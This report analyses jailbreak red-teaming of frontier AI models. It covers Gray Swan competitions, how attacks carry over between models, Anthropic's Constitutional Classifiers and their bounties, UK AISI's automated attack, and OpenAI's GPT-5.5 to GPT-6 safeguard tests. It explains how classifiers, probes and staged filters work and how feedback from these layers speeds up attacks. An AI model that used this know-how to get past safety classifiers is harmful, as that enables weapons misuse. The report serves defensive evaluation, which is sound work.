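Gray Swan keeps a private benchmark of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time on chemical requests and 2.9% of the time on biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but they are for one attempt, and an attacker can make hundreds.

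### Attacks that carry over between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. An attack's success depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models.

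The pattern is probably real despite the small sample of 44 attacks, because the 2025 competition showed it too. Participants may have made it look stronger by taking attacks that had worked on one model and trying them on the next. An attack also didn't always work a second time on the same model, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence that the vulnerability was fixed.

Some attacks also carried over between tasks. One participant's template, with only minor rewording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues call an attack universal if it works in at least three scenarios, a much lower bar than the ten out of ten that Anthropic required in its first bounty.

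Because attacks carry over between models, the models' survival times are not independent. When someone breaks the strongest model, the developers of weaker ones should expect the same attack to work on theirs, possibly on the same day.

The carry-over of attacks between models also makes progress harder to measure. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the rerun attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gap may come from the choice of attacks, because the set included some that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none that they had developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

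### Effort, prizes and definitions

A competition is useful because many people attack many models under the same rules. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the 2026 results, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions show how well defenses work against attackers who keep adapting. Most models in that competition were each attacked by 130 to 160 people, so the differences in their results are unlikely to come from a few models being ignored.

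Prizes can pull effort toward easy targets. Gray Swan's *Presenting the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (2024) set the goal of breaking as many models as possible, as quickly as possible, which gives people little reason to spend a week on the hardest one. Prizes can also pull effort toward shortening prompts. In their human contest, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge.

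The attempt counts are mixed evidence on how much this matters. In 2025, a participant earned no extra points for breaking the same behavior on the same model twice, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew about 119,000 attempts, compared with 76,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. In the 2026 results the pattern reversed, with 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Organizers can apparently direct effort to the hard models with the right scoring rules.

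Crowd size is also a poor guide to skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Some of the recent rise in attempts needed per break could therefore come from a weaker field of attackers. This is hard to check because competitions rarely publish the hours participants spent, although Anthropic did for its 2025 demonstration.

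Definitions of harm also vary, and the wording of the instructions alone can change the outcome. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises, including Gray Swan and UK AISI competitions, and rewrote them into 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version against five open models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but the study gives good reason to read each competition's instructions before comparing success rates.

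Finally, the organizer has a financial interest in the results. Gray Swan sells an automated attack tool and a product that monitors and protects deployed AI systems. Frequent breaks help sell both, and Cygnet's survival in 2024 was good publicity for the company's own defense. AI developers also sponsor the prizes, and at their request Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models when it published the 2025 results.

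Having UK AISI decide the appeals in 2025 was a safeguard against bias. Organizers can also reduce bias by having rival teams supply the defenses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a contest in which teams built defenses to keep a model from revealing a secret, then attacked one another's defenses. Attackers got past every defense at least once.

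## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has put successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers through at least six rounds of human testing since 2024. This testing concentrates attackers on one family of defenses, whereas competitions such as Gray Swan's spread them over a dozen or more models. The classifier versions differ a lot, but people often quote a result for one as if it applied to another.

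### How the first system works

Constitutional Classifiers are named after what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of rules describing in ordinary language what the system should block and what it should allow. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted topics essential, because without it the classifiers tend to flag too much ordinary science.

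A language model then turns the rules into training examples. This model has not been trained to refuse, so it will write both harmful and harmless requests and answers for every category on the list. The team adds variants by translating the examples, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and it has a model invent further attacks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

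This data is used to train two more language models, an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier has the harder task because it must stop a harmful answer before the user has read much of it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

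During training, each example answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the classifier makes a prediction at every token. The training penalizes the gap between each prediction and the label, then adds up the penalties. The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so in practice the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because only one token per answer then affects the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture:

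score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

### The prototype bounty

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of about 800 applicants whom Claude 3 Opus had scored for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 were active participants, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. These participants put in more than 3,000 hours over two months.

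The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To grade the answers, the team had a model without safeguards answer each question and made a checklist of the details it gave. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as much on the checklist as the average answer from the model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also try once more after learning which of their submitted answers had passed, feedback that a real attacker would not get.

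Anthropic received 113 reports and kept 85 after removing those that were off topic, invalid or out of date. None of the 85 passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. When the team required the full detail of an answer given without safeguards, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

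Jailbreaks succeeded on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30, so a different set of ten questions could have produced a different result.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that the checklist overstated the severity of the leaks, because many of the highest-scoring answers were long or vague and contained the right terms without usable instructions. The examples they published support this, but the judgment comes from the company that built the defense.

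Sharma and colleagues add a simple model, which they call illustrative, of why partial leaks may not help an attacker much. Suppose a weapons project has ten steps that each require a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one at each step, which is about what the best participant achieved. The chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker tries each one only once. A patient attacker would try again, and a method that works on one question will often work on similar ones.

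The bigger problem with the prototype was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. A filter that blocks that much will also stop attacks that a usable filter would miss, so the bounty result is weak evidence of how a commercial version would have done.

### The revised system

Anthropic then built a usable version by basing the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanding the list of permitted topics and resetting the thresholds. This version cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in a test about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

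The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few for Sharma and colleagues to rule out chance. The figure also applies only to chemical weapons. When the team used the same methods with the broader rules from the bounty, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of traffic. That is still far below 44%, but more than four times the figure Anthropic usually quotes.

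The team also replayed a tenth of the queries from the bounty against different combinations of defenses. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on a model with only its refusal training, 2% with the prototype's input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. They succeeded even less often against the revised system, but participants had designed them for the prototype, and attacks designed for the revised system might have succeeded more often.

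At the start of 2025, Anthropic had strong results from tests with human attackers, but for a system it could not deploy. It had tested the usable system mostly with automated evaluations.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while a newer set of classifiers protected it. The test had eight questions, which Anthropic called levels, all about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants whether each answer had passed.

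Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. The count includes only people who got past the first question, so others may have tried and failed. Four participants passed all eight levels, on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had a universal method. Anthropic called another method borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the method for some of the other questions.

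Of the $55,000 paid out, $10,000 was for the first full pass and $20,000 was for the first universal jailbreak. The remaining $25,000 went to the other two finishers, who had not qualified for either prize.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published three months later, states that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. Together they account for about 200 of the 3,700 hours. The average participant spent about 11 hours. A skilled person needed a little over one working week, not the years of full-time work that a headline of "3,700 hours" suggests.

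Even the successful participants progressed slowly. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, and the eighth took at least three more hours of work after they had passed the first seven. Someone trying to make a real weapon would have no grader and could check an answer only by trying it.

Passing answers usually contained less detail than the unguarded model's answers. On the sixth question, for example, they scored an average of 6.0 on the checklist, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so these scores may understate how much detail they could have obtained.

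The automated grader also made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed 0.26% of results, too few to matter much. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short.

### Why the two tests are not comparable

The defense withstood more than 3,000 hours of testing in 2024, and testers broke it within 3,700 hours in 2025. Almost everything about the test had changed between the two, so these results don't show that the defense got worse.

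| | Prototype bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Attackers | 183 active, by invitation | 339 past the first question, open to anyone |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Pass mark, compared with an unguarded answer | 50% | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
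| Feedback | One retry for most of the program | Automated grader, many rounds |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Not published |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

Some of these changes helped the attackers. The demonstration's classifiers probably refused far less readily, and the grader let people improve an answer step by step. The questions also covered a single field, so a method that worked on one was more likely to work on the others.

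Anthropic published the passing score for each question in the demonstration and the average score of unguarded answers. On seven of the eight questions, the passing score was more than half that average. This made the demonstration harder for attackers, because an answer good enough for the bounty could have failed.

The crowds also differed in how long individuals kept trying. Active participants in the bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, less than any of the four winners needed in the demonstration. Some must have spent much longer, but many probably stopped before success became likely, even though the group's total hours were large.

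### The version deployed with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first put the classifiers into a major product on May 22, 2025, with Claude Opus 4. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 was this capable but could no longer rule it out. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

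Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the updated classifiers, which then guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty ended four days before the launch, and its participants moved to a continuing bounty on Opus 4, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak takes 50 hours.

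At the time, Anthropic disclosed only that this bounty and other red-teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had fixes for them. It gave more detail on the limits of its earlier evidence. The deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, both of which could make them easier to break. The questions a real attacker needs answered might also be easier, and attackers would get better with practice.

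Most of the published evidence for the deployed version therefore came from automated tests on known attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks saved from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. The previous system had withstood thousands of hours of human testing despite its lower score, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the new system would last longer against new attacks.

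Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, and planned to repair the classifiers each time one appeared. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on machine-written variations of attacks from the first half of the prototype bounty. This cut the success rate of second-half attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false positive rate on advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making a new classifier this way took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took another hour or two, and deploying it sometimes took days.

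The classifiers' biology-only scope led to a misunderstanding. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch, reported that FAR.AI had found a simple universal jailbreak of Opus 4 in a six-hour test. The test concerned a chemical weapon, which the new classifiers did not yet cover. Six hours is therefore a fair measure of how Opus 4 as a whole held up on chemical weapons, but not of how the biology classifiers performed.

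The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Bounties test the classifiers where they are running, so even a perfect result would not have covered this traffic.

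Government testers had more success than the demonstration's crowd. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment. The testers had access to the classifiers' scores, internal documents, a list of known weaknesses and copies of the models without safeguards, and they found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but restructured the whole defense in response to one jailbreak. Anthropic did not publish how many hours the testing took, so we can't tell how much faster the extra access made the testers.

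### What changed in Constitutional Classifiers++

The second generation appeared in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive designs that led to it, each tested by bounty participants.

The first change replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which makes it harder to hide harmful content by splitting it between the question and the answer. The team could reuse its existing input classifier without special training, but running it on the answers as well accounts for the 50% rise in compute.

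To reduce compute, the second design put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one for a decision. Many false alarms were acceptable because the small classifier only referred suspicious exchanges and did not refuse them. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this design cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

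The production system reduced computation further by replacing the small classifier with an activation probe, which multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

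Like the first output classifier, the probe had to judge exchanges partway through, but its training labels applied to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless words. If every token counts equally, the probe learns to give those words a 50% chance of being harmful. The team therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A harmless opening has a low score and almost no weight, so the probe can rate it as harmless with little penalty. Confident false alarms are penalized heavily because their scores are high.

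If the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first model to get this system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

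### What attackers found in the four systems

For all four designs, including the older pair of classifiers, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on a checklist as an answer from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produces passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

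| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 27.8% | 0.036% |
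| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In its summary of the new system, Anthropic says the earlier bounty program found one universal jailbreak, which matches the February 2025 demonstration. But the first row shows four more, which participants found in a later version of the same design. They reported taking an average of 27 hours each. The model and type of classifier match those in the May 2025 bounty, so these were probably among the jailbreaks Anthropic mentioned without details when it launched Opus 4.

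The 27 hours are also fewer than the 50 that winners averaged in the demonstration. One figure is self-reported, the other is Anthropic's estimate, and the questions were different. Still, Anthropic had warned of such a drop when it made the classifiers smaller and less quick to refuse.

The exchange classifier lasted longer. Participants found only one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. But Anthropic's claim that the classifier cut successful attacks by more than half is based on very few cases. Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate.

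Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak in the bounty for the two classifiers in sequence got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. This standard is stricter than the half-detail rule they apply to the other systems, so some of the five vulnerabilities may have been universal by that rule. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

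The production system had the best result. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Its test also had the fewest attempts. At the previous system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced one or two vulnerabilities, so finding one does not show that the production system is stronger than its predecessor. At the original pair of classifiers' rate, that number of attempts would have produced about four. This larger difference is better evidence of progress but could still be luck.

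Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their checklists, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted the money toward universal attacks. These changes should have helped or motivated the attackers, so the raw rate understates how well the production system did. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how outside experts fared against the system.

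The savings in compute are much clearer than the gains in robustness. The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the original pair of classifiers, and Anthropic estimates it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic ran the system silently on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had reported a year earlier, but that figure came from a research version. The first-generation design refused 0.073% in production, so the real drop was about a third. The two designs in between refused less than the final one. These differences hardly matter to most users, but people who work in biology or chemistry will see more refusals than average.

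The testing also revealed more faults in the surrounding software, like the one that had briefly released flagged text in the prototype bounty. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers should test the whole installed system.

### The automated attack of February 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The attack had taken months to develop, but producing the jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

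UK AISI did not name the version it attacked, but it must have been later than the February 2025 demonstration, from either the first or the second generation. Although UK AISI described the target as the defense that had withstood 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, which points to the demonstration, it used biology questions on a deployed system. Anthropic never deployed the demonstration's classifiers, and they guarded against questions about chemical weapons.

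A later experiment at Anthropic shows that the attack also works on a second-generation classifier. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran the attack and checked the results with the exchange classifier that Anthropic was then using for biology. Between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful requests got past the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It isn't clear whether the probe was also running, and if it wasn't, the full production system might have caught more. Anthropic had also developed countermeasures specific to this attack by February. Because the experiment tested single exchanges, it doesn't show whether monitoring across many queries would have caught the attacker.

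Most of the other jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried, including many from bounties and government testers, hardly ever got past the same classifier. One exception succeeded 84% of the time on two of the three models.

Zhu and colleagues' main finding weakens another part of Anthropic's earlier case. In 2025, the company had argued that even a successful jailbreak often makes the model much less capable, which gives some protection when the classifiers fail. As evidence, Cunningham and colleagues reported that two jailbreaks cut Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But when Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, the loss shrank as models improved. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with as much reasoning time as it could use. With the automated attack, Opus 4.6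 lost only 2%.

The loss may still be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with the model working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make their models less useful.

Anthropic has kept replacing the classifiers since then. In an October 2026 progress update, Anthropic reported that it had run bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and used the bounties to evaluate its own automated red-teaming system. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. If attackers faced all three generations within those five months, none was in place for long, and the 1,736 hours of testing reported in January were probably done on a system that Anthropic no longer uses.

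## GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the UK AI Security Institute's timed tests

Anthropic's hour counts mostly add up the work of large crowds, including many people who never succeeded. UK AISI instead reports how long its own experts took to develop a universal jailbreak. It tests models from several companies, so its times also allow a rough comparison between them.

### From ten minutes to more than seven hours

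The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives more detail on the comparison Davies described between two unnamed models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests about biological misuse. The jailbreak for the earlier model took 10 minutes to find and worked 98% of the time. The one for the later model took more than seven hours and worked 89% of the time. The report's figure of a 40-fold increase comes from these times, since seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes.

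The two times measure different kinds of work. On the earlier model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. On the later model, the expert had to invent a new attack. Someone who already knew that attack could presumably have used it in minutes too.

The increase is also based on one timed effort per model, and the two models may come from different companies. This matters because the report's other comparisons show that companies differ a lot even at the same time.

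| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open and closed models | 20 minutes (open weights) | 5 hours (closed) |

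The first comparison measured only whether the model complied, while the last three required a jailbreak to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The AI Security Institute also measured the weak link between capability and robustness that Davies mentioned. Using attacks from the agent competition it ran with Gray Swan in 2025, it found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The difference in robustness between companies depends more on how much they invest in defenses and which of their models get the best ones.

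Biological requests may be easier to guard against because they have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more of them without annoying customers. Even so, the safeguards did not cover all of them, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models do badly because attackers can easily remove their guardrails, and the developer cannot repair copies that others are running.

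UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It argues that this delay is useful even though every system it tested eventually broke. Building a model with a given capability gets cheaper every year, so dangerous capabilities will probably reach poorly guarded models. Strong defenses on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare before that happens.

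### GPT-5.5 and the fix that UK AISI could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. By then, hacking was as pressing a concern as biology. One of UK AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two earlier OpenAI models in the comparison never did.

Besides training the model to refuse, OpenAI screened its conversations in two stages. A fast classifier checked whether the content concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compared the answer with a list of threats and blocked high-risk answers. Security professionals who verified their identity could apply for looser limits.

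According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of these cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model used tools over many turns. FAR.AI requires only 75% to call a jailbreak universal, so this result doesn't depend on a loose definition of the term.

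OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the final version but couldn't, because the copy OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. The six hours therefore apply to a pre-launch version, and the test gives no survival time for the version customers received. The changes may have made the safeguards much stronger, or a small adjustment to the jailbreak may have been enough to get past them.

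OpenAI did have other evidence for the final version. Separate teams of outside experts had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and the released version blocked every serious jailbreak they found and OpenAI verified. In similar tests on biology, experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but the safety reasoner caught the most important attacks. These tests replayed known attacks, so they show that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but they don't measure how long an expert would need to find another one.

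### New defenses for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 followed on July 9, 2026, in three versions: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna. Sol completed the same simulated network attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5 in the newer round of tests. A jailbreak of Sol would therefore be more useful to an attacker than one of GPT-5.5.

The main new defense was a set of activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the kind of probe that Anthropic had put into its own system in January. When one flags an answer, the system pauses the output until a separate check decides whether to block the rest. Without the pause, an attacker would keep receiving text while the slower check ran. Luna did not get these classifiers and relied on the older topic classifiers and the safety reasoner.

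OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, and OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. The higher block rate shows that the safeguards are stricter, but a determined attacker may still find gaps in them.

Without the surrounding safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation about as well as GPT-5.5 did. On severe biological requests, the share of safe responses fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore had to come from the surrounding safeguards.

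### 700,000 GPU hours and a month of private testing

OpenAI says its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of 700,000 GPU hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is about 80 years on a single chip.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps, to see how useful it would be to an attacker. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With all the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%. The safeguards had stopped nearly nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but a patient attacker could still do a lot with the remaining successes.

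OpenAI then strengthened the system, and the rate for this jailbreak fell to 0%. A second search of the same size, from scratch against the repaired system, would have been a much harder test than retrying an attack OpenAI already had.

Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3. All four had worked with OpenAI before and knew its policies and systems. OpenAI repaired weaknesses as the organizations reported them, and it says it had dealt with every finding by the launch. OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks they found or how many hours they worked, so this testing does not show how long the safeguards took to break.

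### What UK AISI found in every round

UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, even though OpenAI made repairs between rounds. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The model also seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

A small team of experts got further in hours than OpenAI's automated search did with decades of computing time. The comparison is imperfect because the experts and the search may have attacked different versions and OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for UK AISI's jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that in mid-2026 a developer could not rely on automated search to replace skilled people.

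Every round of testing produced a universal jailbreak, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The repairs most likely stopped particular attacks but left close variants working. If each repair had fixed a large share of the remaining vulnerabilities, later rounds should have taken much longer or ended without a universal jailbreak. OpenAI does not give a time for each round, so a modest slowdown could have gone unreported.

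OpenAI says that by the launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but it does not say that it had fixed them all. This is more cautious than its description of the repairs for the private teams' findings.

OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. A few hours of expert work hardly meets that standard by itself. OpenAI can reply that UK AISI had help that no criminal would have, and that a real attacker would also have to avoid account bans throughout a long operation.

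On August 6, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, while the July versions stayed in Codex, its coding tool. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, says the new versions kept the July safeguards, and its safeguards section reports no new test by UK AISI. Two different models were then in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI's times came only from the July version.

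### How grey-box access changes the times

An ordinary user whose attack fails may see only a refusal or an answer that stops partway. In the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI had the classifier readings and policy wording mentioned in the first section, along with the safety reasoner's explanations of its decisions.

Seeing which layers an attack has passed can save an attacker a lot of time. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and each new variation has a one-in-ten chance of passing each layer. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked will need an average of 1,000 variations (10 × 10 × 10). An attacker who can see which layers it passed can keep the parts that worked and change the rest, and will need about 30 (10 + 10 + 10). At two minutes per attempt, the first search takes 33 hours and the second takes one.

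The real advantage is probably smaller, because a change that gets past one layer may make another harder to pass, and ordinary users can sometimes work out which layer stopped them. But the example shows how a defense that a well-informed tester can break in an afternoon could take an equally skilled outsider a week.

UK AISI's times may also be longer than a real attacker would need, because its experts were looking for new jailbreaks, while a criminal might copy one from someone else. However, the times exclude preparation, such as the months UK AISI spent developing its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. They also exclude the experience it gained from studying more than 30 leading AI systems by the end of 2025.

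A grey-box time is best read as roughly the least time a skilled attacker would need when starting without a known jailbreak. FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is near the other extreme, since FAR.AI used no inside information or adaptive attacks, and it found no universal jailbreak. A capable outsider who adapts would presumably do better than FAR.AI did but take longer than a grey-box tester, and neither test measures how long that outsider would need.

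Grey-box times also give developers an incentive to limit testers' access. A developer that gives testers generous access will find and fix more weaknesses, but its product will appear to break faster than that of a competitor who gives them none. Comparing two companies' times therefore requires knowing what the testers could see. OpenAI does not describe the access UK AISI had during its six hours on GPT-5.5, so the GPT-5.5 time may not be comparable with those for GPT-5.6, even though UK AISI tested both.

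### GPT-6 Astra and stronger refusals

GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest cyber risk category, "Critical", because with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI says it mainly strengthened the safeguards around the model for GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra.

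OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often five models refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the surrounding safeguards turned off. The table shows three of the five categories and includes results for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed on September 22.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
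| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

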